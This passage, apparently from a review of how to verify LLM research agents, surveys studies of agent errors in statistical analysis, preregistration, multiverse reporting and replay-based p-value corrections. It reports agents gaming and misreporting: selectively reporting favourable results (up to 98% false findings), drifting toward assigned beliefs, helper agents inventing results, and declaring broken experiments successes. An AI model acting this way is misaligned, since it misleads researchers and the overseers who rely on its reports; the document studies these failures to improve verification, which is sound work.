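*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) reports an agent system making this mistake on real patient data. The system, also called VERITAS, is a team of LLM agents that tests medical hypotheses on collections of scans. The agents agree on a plan, use software to outline the relevant structures in the images, write and run statistical code, and give a verdict. Automatic checks examine the output of each stage.

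One hypothesis stated that brain tumours without a mutation in the IDH gene have a larger enhancing volume, the part that lights up on a scan after an injection of contrast dye, than tumours with the mutation. This is true by a wide margin in the dataset of 495 patients. A direct comparison gives a p-value of about $10^{-28}$ and an effect size of 0.71, on a scale where 1 would mean that every tumour in one group has a larger enhancing volume than every tumour in the other. VERITAS, running on GPT-5.2, got this hypothesis wrong in all five runs.

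One run ended after six attempts at the code because a format check rejected the agent's results file. The file listed tumour grade (a rating of how aggressive the tumour is) among the predictors, while the plan listed it as a covariate (a variable to adjust for). The regression is the same under either label.

The other four runs passed every check. Their code estimated the effect of IDH status on the logarithm of enhancing volume after adjusting for grade. The coefficient was −0.137 with p = 0.593, and the agents concluded that there was no significant association. The run that stopped early also adjusted for grade, so it would probably have reached the same conclusion.

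Stoffl and colleagues explain that tumours without the mutation are mostly grade IV, the most aggressive, and that grade IV tumours enhance the most. In their view, grade lies on the path from IDH status to enhancement, like the blood concentration in the drug example, so adjusting for it removes the effect. Even if they are wrong about the biology, the agents made an error, because the hypothesis was that the two groups differ and the agents tested whether they differ among tumours of the same grade.

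None of the automatic checks could have caught this error. They confirmed, for example, that the p-value lay between 0 and 1, that the confidence interval contained the estimate, and that the verdict agreed with the statistics. A separate critic agent was told to confirm that the code made any adjustment the plan called for, so it should have objected if the code had avoided the error by leaving grade out.

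More criticism from a model didn't help either. The critic normally reviewed only the stages that involved code. In a test with smaller models, the researchers had it review the planning and interpretation too, and the share of runs with the correct evidence label fell from 63.4% to 53.2%. One reason was that the critic recommended adjusted tests where the reference analysis was a simple comparison.

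Forbidding adjustment for grade would be just as wrong. Another hypothesis in the same benchmark is that IDH status is linked to the enhancing share of a tumour after adjustment for grade, so testing it requires that adjustment.

"Adjust for possible confounders" is good general advice that the agents applied in the wrong place. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, saw something similar when models received written guidance with their tasks. One task told the model to fill in missing ages with the median. The guidance suggested copying the previous row's value, and the model did that instead. On statistical tasks, models passed 29.4% without guidance and 28.6% with it. The models were old, such as GPT-4o, and couldn't run code, so the low pass rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the age example shows that a model can follow general advice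 over the task's own instructions.

Stoffl and colleagues suggest having agents draw a causal graph before they choose what to adjust for. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) describes one system that already does this, CATE-B, which builds a graph and selects the adjustment variables from it. The agent could still draw an arrow the wrong way, but a specialist can read a graph with three or four variables in a minute. That makes the graph a good thing for a human to check, like the short lists of assumptions that Medvedev and colleagues had a researcher approve.

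### What it takes to catch each kind of error

Most methodological errors have an easy version that a rule can catch and a hard version that it can't.

| Error | A rule can catch | A model with domain knowledge may catch | Needs new data or an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | The same patient in the training and test data | A predictor that doctors record only after the outcome | Test questions that the model may have met in training |
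| Wrong test | An ordinary t-test on repeated patient numbers | A few implausible readings that produce the whole effect | Samples processed in batches that nobody recorded |
| Wrong adjustment | Adjusting for something measured after treatment, if the file has dates | Adjusting for tumour grade in the VERITAS case | A common cause that nobody measured |
| Wrong metric | A score that ignores the direction of the hypothesis | A score that doesn't measure what the question asks about | An automatic labeller that makes more mistakes in one group |
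| Weak baseline | A rival method that got fewer tuning runs | A well-known stronger method missing from the comparison | A stronger method that nobody has run on this data |

The table shows what each check could catch in principle, but real verifiers catch less. Luo and colleagues' auditor missed about one in six planted leaks, even with access to the code and logs.

A rule works when someone can state its condition in advance and the record contains the facts needed to check it. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents Brain Researcher, a system for brain-imaging studies that enforces such conditions and leaves other judgements to the researcher. In one study, an agent compared brain activity across cultures by pooling published results. The system did not treat the outcome as confirmed, partly because each subgroup had only six to eight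 entries, well short of the recommended 17.

In the same project, Chen and colleagues added a new check after a human reviewer found an error that the automatic review had missed. One hypothesis predicted that patients and healthy people would differ more in connections between brain networks than in connections within them. The agent counted every significant result as support, including those in the opposite direction, so the hypothesis appeared to hold almost everywhere. The reviewer found the error by reading the code and outputs, and after the correction only 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis. The new check tests whether the scoring rule matches the predicted direction, and it should catch this mistake automatically in future.

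Models can catch errors that nobody has written a rule for. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several models given only a published paper on gesture recognition independently found data leakage in it. But the test covered one flaw in one paper, and Luo and colleagues' auditor did no better than chance without the code and logs. A model's objection is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate than as a conclusion. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a checker for clinical-trial reports that works this way. Fixed rules recompute the percentages, while a language model reads the analysis plan and flags items for review. A flagged item counts as a finding only after a fixed rule or a person confirms it.

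The errors in the last column can look harmless in the record. Suppose a language model reads the notes of 1,000 patients who took a drug and 1,000 who didn't, and labels who felt dizzy. In fact, 20% of each group did. The model produces no false positives, but it finds 90% of the cases in the drug group and 70% in the other, perhaps because doctors write fuller notes about patients on a new drug. Although 96% of its labels are correct, it reports 180 cases against 140, which gives p ≈ 0.015 for a side effect that doesn't exist.

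*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states the condition that this labeller breaks. If $Y$ is the true label, $\hat{Y}$ the model's label and $X$ the factors under study, the errors must average zero for every value of $X$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}-Y \mid X]=0.$$

High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a real LLM judge whose agreement with human raters was "substantial" by the usual standard, but whose scores produced a false finding that appeared highly significant. To find or correct such an error, someone has to collect new data by labeling a sample by hand.

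A weak baseline can make a poor method look good even when every reported number is correct. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), agents choose a limited number of experiments to work out which variables cause which. The best language model scored 31.7% on a measure that combines the share of true causal links it found with the share of its proposed links that were correct. Random guessing scored 23.6%, so a paper that compared the model only with guessing could report a success. But an older statistical algorithm, paired with a simple rule for choosing experiments, scored 42.7%. A verifier can flag the missing comparison if it has information about the algorithm, but someone still has to run the algorithm to find out how it scores.

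### Whether stronger models make the check unnecessary

Many of these are textbook mistakes, so a good enough model should know the right method. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. It gave 19 models 56 brain-imaging tasks, once with written instructions on tools, steps and settings and once with only the goal. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.994 out of 1 with the instructions and 0.949 without them. The open-weight models' scores fell by an average of 0.38 without the instructions. The best models can evidently work out most of a standard method for themselves.

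When the plan is right, current agents also carry it out well. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou and colleagues (2026) fixed the analysis plan and gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 software built for the task. The model recovered the true effect in nine of ten datasets. As models improve, verifiers can probably check routine choices less closely.

A model may know a suitable method and still not use it. Miao and colleagues describe a task on whether tumours with more mutations also differ in purity. GPT-5.4 noticed the outliers in the data, but ran an ordinary linear regression and reported a highly significant association that came from those few points. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant association. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), where agents operate scientific software, Claude Opus 5 measured displacements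 that varied, then applied the same shift to correct them all. A verifier can catch such lapses by comparing what the agent observed with what it did next.

Better models may still make mistakes, but of a different kind. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) sorted wrong answers by the first error in each. GPT-5.4's first error was most often a wrong or misapplied method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer errors of that sort but more often misdescribed how the variables were related.

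A larger difficulty is that the fact that determines whether the method suits the question may be missing from the model's input. If the columns are called only X, M and Y, no model can tell from the three correlations whether $M$ is a blood concentration or an age. Nor can any model count the patients in a shuffled file without patient numbers. A strong model has an advantage over a weak one because it can identify missing information and request it. A verifier should therefore check that the agent stated its assumptions about how the data arose, and that someone who knows the data's origin has confirmed them.

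There is also often no single right method. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) ran two coding agents 20 times each on one question about immigration and support for social policy. One agent chose as wide a variety of analyses as human researchers had, and the other used nearly three times as many. Their estimates mostly agreed with the human consensus, so the variety did little harm. It mattered more in Brain Researcher's study of connections between brain networks. The hypothesis held in every comparison that used either of two common measures of correlation, and in none that used either of two alternatives. An agent could understand all four measures and still not know which one the hypothesis was about.

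Even the best models sometimes repeat the mistake in the blood-pressure trial. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra judge claims from published Alzheimer's studies using the patient data. All 18 runs reproduced their numbers and passed the predefined checks, but only 73.1% of the conclusions matched those of experts. For one claim, Claude's interval for the effect included zero, which should have left the question open, but Claude called the claim supported because 94% of its alternative analyses were significant. Those analyses all used the same participants, so they were no more independent than four readings from one patient.

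## Checking for selection across many analyses

In that Alzheimer's case, Claude at least reported its alternative analyses. But an agent can run many analyses and report only the most favourable result. Each analysis may use a suitable test and correct code, and the reported number may match the code's output. The error is in how the agent chose what to report, so no single step contains it.

### How chance produces a finding

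Suppose the blood-pressure agent now averages each patient's readings, as it should. The trial also recorded 19 other outcomes, such as cholesterol, weight and hours of sleep, and the drug affects none of the 20. The agent runs a correct t-test on each. Every test has a 95% chance of giving a p-value above 0.05, so if the outcomes are unrelated, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

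| Tests of effects that don't exist | Chance of at least one p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Real outcomes usually overlap, which lowers these figures, but only near-identical outcomes would bring them back to 5%.

Suppose the test on sleep gives p = 0.017. That would be significant if it were the only planned test. But across 20 independent tests with no real effects, the smallest p-value is 0.017 or lower 29% of the time ($1-0.983^{20}$). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. This gives 0.34, which is not significant.

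An agent can do damage without always picking the smallest p-value. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, work through an example with two analyses. The agent reports the first with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is that analysis's own p-value, and otherwise reports the second. It therefore only leans towards the first when the result looks good. Among the cases where it reports the first analysis, the chance of a false finding is

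$$\frac{\int_0^{0.05}(1-t)\,dt}{1/2}=2(0.05)-0.05^2=0.0975,$$

nearly double the 5% that the test is supposed to allow.

### Why scoring the steps doesn't reveal it

Compare two agents. One decided to study sleep before opening the file and ran a single test. The other ran all 20 tests and reported sleep. The step that tests sleep has the same code and the same output in both traces, so a verifier that scores steps one by one must give it the same mark. The other 19 steps in the longer trace are correct too, so averaging the scores or taking the lowest doesn't help. (Sampling many attempts and keeping the one a verifier scores highest adds another round of selection.)

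A verifier that reads the whole trace can detect that the report leaves out 19 tests. But selection can also happen without extra tests. An agent might plot all 20 outcomes, notice that the groups differ in sleep, and test only that. It ran only one test, but with different data it would have tested a different outcome. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths.

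To detect selection, a verifier therefore needs information that the reported analysis doesn't contain, such as the total number of runs, a plan that someone fixed before seeing the data, or the results of other reasonable analyses.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether an agent's prior beliefs affect which analysis it reports. They chose four disputed questions, about immigration and support for welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, they gave 20 agents one belief and 20 the opposing belief, in a short paragraph of instructions. The data, the question and the request for rigorous analysis stayed the same. Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of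 the 100 as its main finding.

On all four questions, the agents' reported results shifted towards their assigned beliefs. For immigration, the agents estimated the change in support for welfare when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration agents differed by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.8 among human research teams with opposing views who had studied the same survey. The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.8 points, so their choices alone could produce a gap.

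In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results moved further apart as they used earlier ones to decide what to try next, and the gap widened again when they picked their main finding. Two agents, for example, saw essentially the same negative association and responded differently, though either response is reasonable by itself. The anti-immigration agent took the association at face value, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had caused it and planned further adjustments.

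Most of the final reports passed review. Miao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, and asked whether it contained a major methodological error. GPT-5.4 passed 137 of 160. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics examined 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, and a majority passed 31. These reviewers often disagreed, so the human pass rate is uncertain. GPT-5.4's pass rates didn't differ significantly between opposing beliefs, so its review didn't indicate which conclusion to distrust.

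A description of the method gives some information about the direction of the result. For example, analyses that measured immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative results, while those that used migration flows tended to give positive ones. Using only such choices and the sample sizes, a simple classifier predicted the sign of the result with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But training it required thousands of other analyses, which a reviewer with one report doesn't have.

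The agents tried many analyses on the immigration question, of which 4,392 passed review, and 71% of those gave a negative estimate. A random draw of ten would have a $1-0.71^{10}$, or 97%, chance of including at least one positive estimate. Anyone who wanted a positive answer could therefore easily find one that passes review.

The experiment encouraged searching in a way most users wouldn't. The instructions required 100 models and a single main finding, with a reminder in every round for the agent to recall its perspective.

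### Disagreement that survives an audit

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) gave its verifier much more information. This auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of every run, including the code and its output.

The agents tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets. The hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and that people who watch more television news have policy views closer to their stated ideology. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, so agents couldn't disagree merely by measuring different things. They used four models, two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, and five sets of instructions. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed the audit.

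| What the instructions told the agent | Share of runs the auditor removed |
|---|---|
| Expect the hypothesis to be false | 21% |
| Nothing either way | 23% |
| Expect the hypothesis to be true | 22% |
| Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Find support by any means and don't mention this aim | 57% |

The auditor removed runs with invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity or no measure of uncertainty. The remaining runs still disagreed, with estimates on the television question ranging from negative to positive. The agents had made different choices about which variables to adjust for, how to combine survey years and how to calculate standard errors.

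Bertran and colleagues write that independent runs "frequently reverse" the verdict on a hypothesis, but they give no overall reversal rate. They do compare how often agents with different instructions called a hypothesis supported. The rates under the most sceptical and most aggressive instructions differed by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. Two runs picked at random, one from each of those groups, would therefore reach conflicting verdicts at least 34% and 66% of the time, respectively. The audit narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

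Auditor errors explain some of the remaining disagreement. The auditor passed 43% of the runs in which agents were told to find support by any means, although the transcripts showed what the agents had tried. A current model would probably catch more of these runs. But a better auditor wouldn't make the verdicts agree, because p-values on the television question varied widely under every set of instructions, including the neutral ones. Two defensible analyses can contradict each other, and a verifier that judges each on its merits should pass both. A pass means that a competent analyst could have reached the result, though others may have reached the opposite one.

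Merely expecting a hypothesis to be true or false made little difference in this study, but beliefs mattered a good deal in Miao and colleagues' study. This may be because their agents had to try 100 models and kept receiving reminders of their beliefs.

### Newer agents

Assigned beliefs seem to affect newer models' results less. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got much the same result. But with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none of the agents assigned a pro- or anti-immigration view reported a significant result that matched it.

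The newer models still report results selectively when the request encourages it. The researchers simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding", which many scientists would consider an ordinary request. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of the trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

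The agents' analyses also pass review more easily than before. In another test, GPT-6-Luna analysed data from a well-known 1994 study of how a higher minimum wage affected jobs in fast-food restaurants. The researchers ran it about 3,000 times on different samples of the restaurants and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. It was at least twice as likely to choose a given measure of employment when that measure gave the most significant result. GPT-6.1-Sol nevertheless judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound, probably correctly in most cases.

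By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the smallest p-value from "about 30 looks" at the data on the same task, and its choice of analysis didn't depend measurably on the result. But the same model selected heavily among analyses of the simulated trials, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

### Complete logs

With a log of every run, a verifier can count the tests and correct the p-value. Many agents now try to do this themselves. On simulated trials, GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models corrected the p-values of nearly all their significant findings, typically for more than 300 tests. But they never returned the corrected p-value as the headline finding, and the openings of their written reports gave it for at most a quarter of significant findings. A verifier can easily catch that omission.

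Deciding what to count is harder. GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses in its main run on the minimum-wage data, and its correction raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When the researchers reran it on samples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. The standard corrections assume a fixed list of tests, but the agent's list changed with the data. A correction for 26 tests can be too weak, because it ignores analyses that the agent would have tried on other data. It can also be too strict for an analysis that the agent would have chosen whatever the data showed.

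Selection across separate sessions is harder to detect from logs. Each run in the study by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Someone could run 20 sessions in parallel, in about 15 minutes and for about $34, and keep only the one with the best result. That session's log would be complete and accurate but would not show the other 19. The agent couldn't disclose them even if asked, because it has no memory of them.

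The count therefore has to include every analysis of the dataset, not just those in one session. If the data sit on a server that records every access, an auditor can see that 20 sessions opened the file, but the record won't include sessions that used a private copy.

### Preregistration

In preregistration, researchers deposit a dated plan with a public registry before collecting their data, naming the hypothesis, the outcome and the test. A verifier can then compare the report with the plan, which is much easier than judging whether a choice was innocent. If the drug trial's plan had named blood pressure as the main outcome, this comparison would expose the switch to sleep.

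A detailed plan also leaves less room for variation. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study, the agents' estimates clustered around the team's original one.

The protection from registering a plan depends on the data not existing yet. If the agent already has the file, it can run 100 analyses, write a plan for the best one, and register it. The plan will be dated before the reported run, so the record will look correct. One solution is for a data holder to release half of the data for exploration, accept a plan, and run the submitted code once on the other half. The data holder also has to limit the number of plans, because 20 separate agent sessions could each submit one. Splitting the data leaves fewer patients for the final test.

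The same difficulty arises when a language model produces the data, for example by labelling texts. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, replicated 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They could make 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect look significant by choosing among 18 models and a few rewordings of the prompt. They recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a preregistration template for experiments whose subjects are AI agents. Registration does not, however, prevent researchers from querying an existing model beforehand.

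Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers commit to running a study on a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher uses current models to settle the prompt and analysis, registers both with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the study on the first qualifying model released. In their data, the median wait would have been about ten days.

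They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, when presumably none were. In the second, models judged which of two days' food had fewer calories, when the later day had fewer about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and noted each case that produced a false effect. The effect failed to appear on the next model in 17 of 23 cases in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second. In the part of the test they had preregistered, it failed to appear in six of seven cases.

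In the calorie result, a false effect meant that a model chose the later day for at least 53% of 100 pairs, which random guessing would do about 31% of the time. If the models had been guessing, about 69% of the false effects would have disappeared on the next model, close to the 73% observed. The protocol may have blocked mostly lucky results rather than prompts that reliably mislead models. Blocking lucky results is still useful, because selecting from many analyses favors them.

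Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher could privately register many plans and reveal only the one that works. An agent could write those plans in minutes. If five independent plans each had a 27% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be about 80%. Some registries block near-duplicate plans or make every plan public after a delay. These measures help only if the registries can link plans from separate sessions to the same project.

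Waiting for a new model also doesn't help when the data are a fixed table of measurements. If the agent has already found that sleep gives p = 0.017, the next model will run the registered code on the same patients and get 0.017 again. The test needs new patients, or patients whose data the agent hasn't seen.

### Multiverse reporting

A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. People used to list the combinations by hand, which was slow, but agents can now generate them. Miao and colleagues built their collection of 4,392 immigration analyses this way for about $100.

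They use such a collection to calculate an "m-value", which measures how unusual a reported result is among the alternatives. If the reported result is $t_0$ and $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn from the collection, then

$$m=2\min\{\Pr(T\le t_0),\ \Pr(T\ge t_0)\}.$$

An m-value is like a p-value, except that it compares a result with those from other analyses of the same data, rather than with what the same analysis would give on other data that might have occurred. Of 897 analyses by human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if analyses were chosen at random from the collection. This is consistent with selective reporting, but the teams may also have had good reasons to use methods that the agents rarely tried.

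The m-value depends on who builds the collection. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views could make an extreme anti-immigration result look typical, with no change to the data or the reported analysis. Thomas and colleagues make the same objection to robustness checks in general, since a researcher can choose which ones to report. An agent that can rerun all the analyses in minutes could build several collections and publish the one most favorable to its result. To prevent this, someone other than the original analyst should generate the collection by rules fixed in advance.

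A typical result can still be the product of selection. In a separate test on the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna was 2.4 times as likely to choose its reported analysis when the result was favourable, but the m-value was an unremarkable 0.23. Agreement across a multiverse also does not make a conclusion right. In the brain-tumour study, four VERITAS runs agreed on the wrong answer because all four had adjusted for tumour grade, and more runs with the same adjustment would only have made that answer look more secure.

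### Replaying the agent

Luo and colleagues exposed selection by reversing the test scores and seeing whether the system's choice changed. Gunsilius and colleagues turn a similar idea into a corrected p-value. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's final code on each. They then start the agent afresh on samples where that analysis looks at least as favourable as it originally did, and on samples where it looks worse, and record how often it chooses the same analysis. The correction is

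$$p_{\text{corrected}}=p\times\frac{\Pr(\text{same choice}\mid\text{result at least as favourable})}{\Pr(\text{same choice})}.$$

If the result doesn't influence the choice, the ratio is 1 and the p-value stays the same. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of the favourable samples and 7.2% of the others. The ratio was 1.72, which raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043.

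This method benefits from the agent's lack of memory, because each replay starts without knowledge of the others. The method also doesn't need a list of the analyses the agent considered. On the simulated trials with no effects, it reduced GPT-6-Luna's false findings from 98% to 5.1%.

Replays take a lot of computation, however. The minimum-wage correction required 3,000. The replay test also detects fewer real effects than a test specified in advance. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the pre-specified test found the effect 79% of the time and the replay test found it 50% of the time. The method also assumes that the agent describes its analysis truthfully and analyses smaller samples in a similar way.

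It also corrects only for the agent's own choices. The researchers assume that the user wrote the prompt without reference to the data. If someone rewrites the prompt after a disappointing result, or runs 20 sessions and submits the best, replaying the submitted session won't account for the discarded ones.

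## Checking whether the conclusion follows from the result

An agent can plan one analysis, choose a suitable method, run it correctly and report the right number, and still write a sentence that the number doesn't support. The step from output to claim involves no code, so a rerun can't check it.

### A null result reported as "no effect"

Suppose a trial compares a blood pressure drug with a placebo. Pressure falls by 3 mmHg more in the drug group, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 7. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, and the agent reports that the drug has no effect.

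The data don't show that there is no effect. The estimate is 3 mmHg, so a true effect of 6 mmHg fits the results just as well as no effect does. The trial may have been too small. With an interval this wide, it would miss a true effect of 5 mmHg about three times in ten. This mistake is common among agents. In the experiment with 936 of them, 68% of the abstracts about null results claimed that the effect was absent.

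A rule can catch it. Let the interval run from $L$ to $U$, and let $\delta$ be the smallest effect that matters. The data support "no effect large enough to matter" only if the whole interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$:

$$-\delta < L \quad\text{and}\quad U < \delta.$$

| Smallest effect that matters | Does the interval from −1 to 7 rule it out? | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|---|
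| 5 | No | The trial can't tell whether the drug has a useful effect |
| 10 | Yes | Any effect is too small to matter |

The rule can't supply $\delta$, which depends on the field and on the drug's cost and side effects. Doctors might well want a drug that lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg. But if the same numbers were points on a 100-point pain scale, and patients noticed only changes of 10 points or more, the second row would apply. An agent that sets $\delta$ after seeing the interval can choose 8 and pass, so the plan should fix $\delta$ before anyone sees the data. Without an agreed $\delta$, a verifier can still flag the words "no effect" and require the agent to report the interval.

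### Accuracy by type of statement

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) directly compared interpretation with computation. The Kosmos system, built by Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective, spends up to 12 hours running analyses and reading papers, then writes reports. The researchers took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by origin. Expert scientists marked each statement as supported or refuted after doing their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. If an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked again.

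The published percentages imply these counts:

| Origin of the statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Every statement in a Kosmos report cites code or a paper, so checking only that each claim has a source would have passed the wrong syntheses along with the right ones. The 57.9% accuracy estimate for syntheses is imprecise because it is based on only 19 statements. Its 95% interval runs from about 36% to 77%, and should be wider because the statements came from only three reports. Experts may also disagree more about interpretations than about calculations.

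Mitchener and colleagues think the figure is low probably because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Kosmos also drew too strong a conclusion in one of its successful analyses. In data from 17 mice, it correctly found that cooling the brain changed the levels of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It concluded that cells were recycling old material, and ruled out that they were making nucleotides from scratch because it found no strong correlation with the raw materials. But the data couldn't rule this out, because they recorded how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast cells were making it.

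Interpretation isn't always the main source of error. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, unsupported conclusions accounted for 10.2% on tasks that required statistical inference, compared with 23.0% for wrong or misapplied methods. The study recorded only the first error in each answer, so the 10.2% leaves out unsupported conclusions that came after a method error.

A flawed analysis can also end without a false claim. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents stop when the earlier stages of an analysis don't justify continuing. Experts read the reports from 32 failures on cases where the agent should have stopped. In 17, the agent stated a conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence had ruled out. In the other 15, it left out the invalid figure or used a substitute that the experts accepted.

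### Success declared after failed experiments

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents take a machine-learning project from idea to paper, three of which failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning and evaluation, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code and the text.

| Project | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination between AI agents that hadn't trained together | Failed while running the experiments | The agent simplified the method and kept returning to an outdated software library |
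| Planning in an unpredictable environment | Failed at evaluation | The new method and the baseline both had a failure rate of zero, so the test couldn't separate them |
| Training a model of an environment on what a vision system perceives, not on pixels | Failed at evaluation | The program supplied zeros in place of real rewards, and the baseline scored 95% below published results |
| Detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety training | Accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI first authors | The detection method failed, and the paper explained why |

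The agents often treated broken experiments as successes. In a shorter post, also called *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra report that agents described both an average error of exactly zero and results from the placeholder rewards as "successful hypothesis validation". An error of exactly zero usually means that the program compared something with itself. Drafts of the papers also claimed to be the first ever in their area.

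Trehan and Chopra trace much of this to evaluators that read the coding agent's summary instead of the raw logs. They suspect the underlying cause is training that rewards agreeableness, although their study couldn't test that. A separate evaluation step helped by flagging that the second project hadn't meaningfully tested its hypothesis and by rating the third project's fidelity to its plan as low. In the fourth, a person had to point out that some outputs were degenerate.

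A rule-based script could catch several of these faults before anyone interprets the results. It can flag an error of exactly zero, a reward that never changes, identical scores for the two methods, or a baseline far below its published value. Four projects are too few to show how common the faults are, and the models are now several generations old.

### Stronger agents on open questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested newer models on two questions from unpublished papers. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for each question. The unpublished papers' authors then reviewed the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

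The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. They were also more willing than Trehan and Chopra's agents to accept negative results, and they dropped their ambitious initial claims when those claims failed the tests. When a later experiment seemed to reverse one agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. On five occasions a helper agent invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught it each time.

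An agent investigated how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The failure of a few signals is weak evidence about the rest, so this is the same mistake as reading "no effect" into an interval from −1 to 7.

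A repeat of this experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, had similar problems. The agent registered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative finding, but its experiments were again too small. The evidence still comes from only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The companion essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also acknowledges that the lead researchers are known for their position in the debate over whether AI will soon improve itself.

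The agents' own AI reviewer had objected that a null result from six hand-designed statistics didn't establish that there was no advantage, and it never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision. But the AI reviews listed the most serious faults beside many minor ones, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of running better experiments. It also isn't clear how well the reviewer can judge quality, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

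### What a model judge sees

A model that judges a conclusion usually reads the argument that the agent wrote to support it. An argument that persuaded the agent may well persuade a judge with similar training. The confidence of the text also affects the judgment. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when reading the abstract than when reading the discussion section, where authors tend to be more careful. The study covered one model and a small set of journals.

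Careful wording can mislead a judge too. Consider three ways to report the interval from −1 to 7:

1. "The drug has no effect."
2. "Although our sample was modest and further work is needed, these findings suggest that the drug is unlikely to have a meaningful effect."
3. "The trial can't tell us whether the drug works."

The second sounds the most scholarly, but it makes nearly the same unsupported claim as the first. The third is blunt and correct. A judge that grades tone would give the second the highest score, and training an agent against such a judge would teach it to add caveats. The agents in the open-ended study added caveats when reviewers criticised them, and one human reviewer complained that the hedging obscured what the agent had done.

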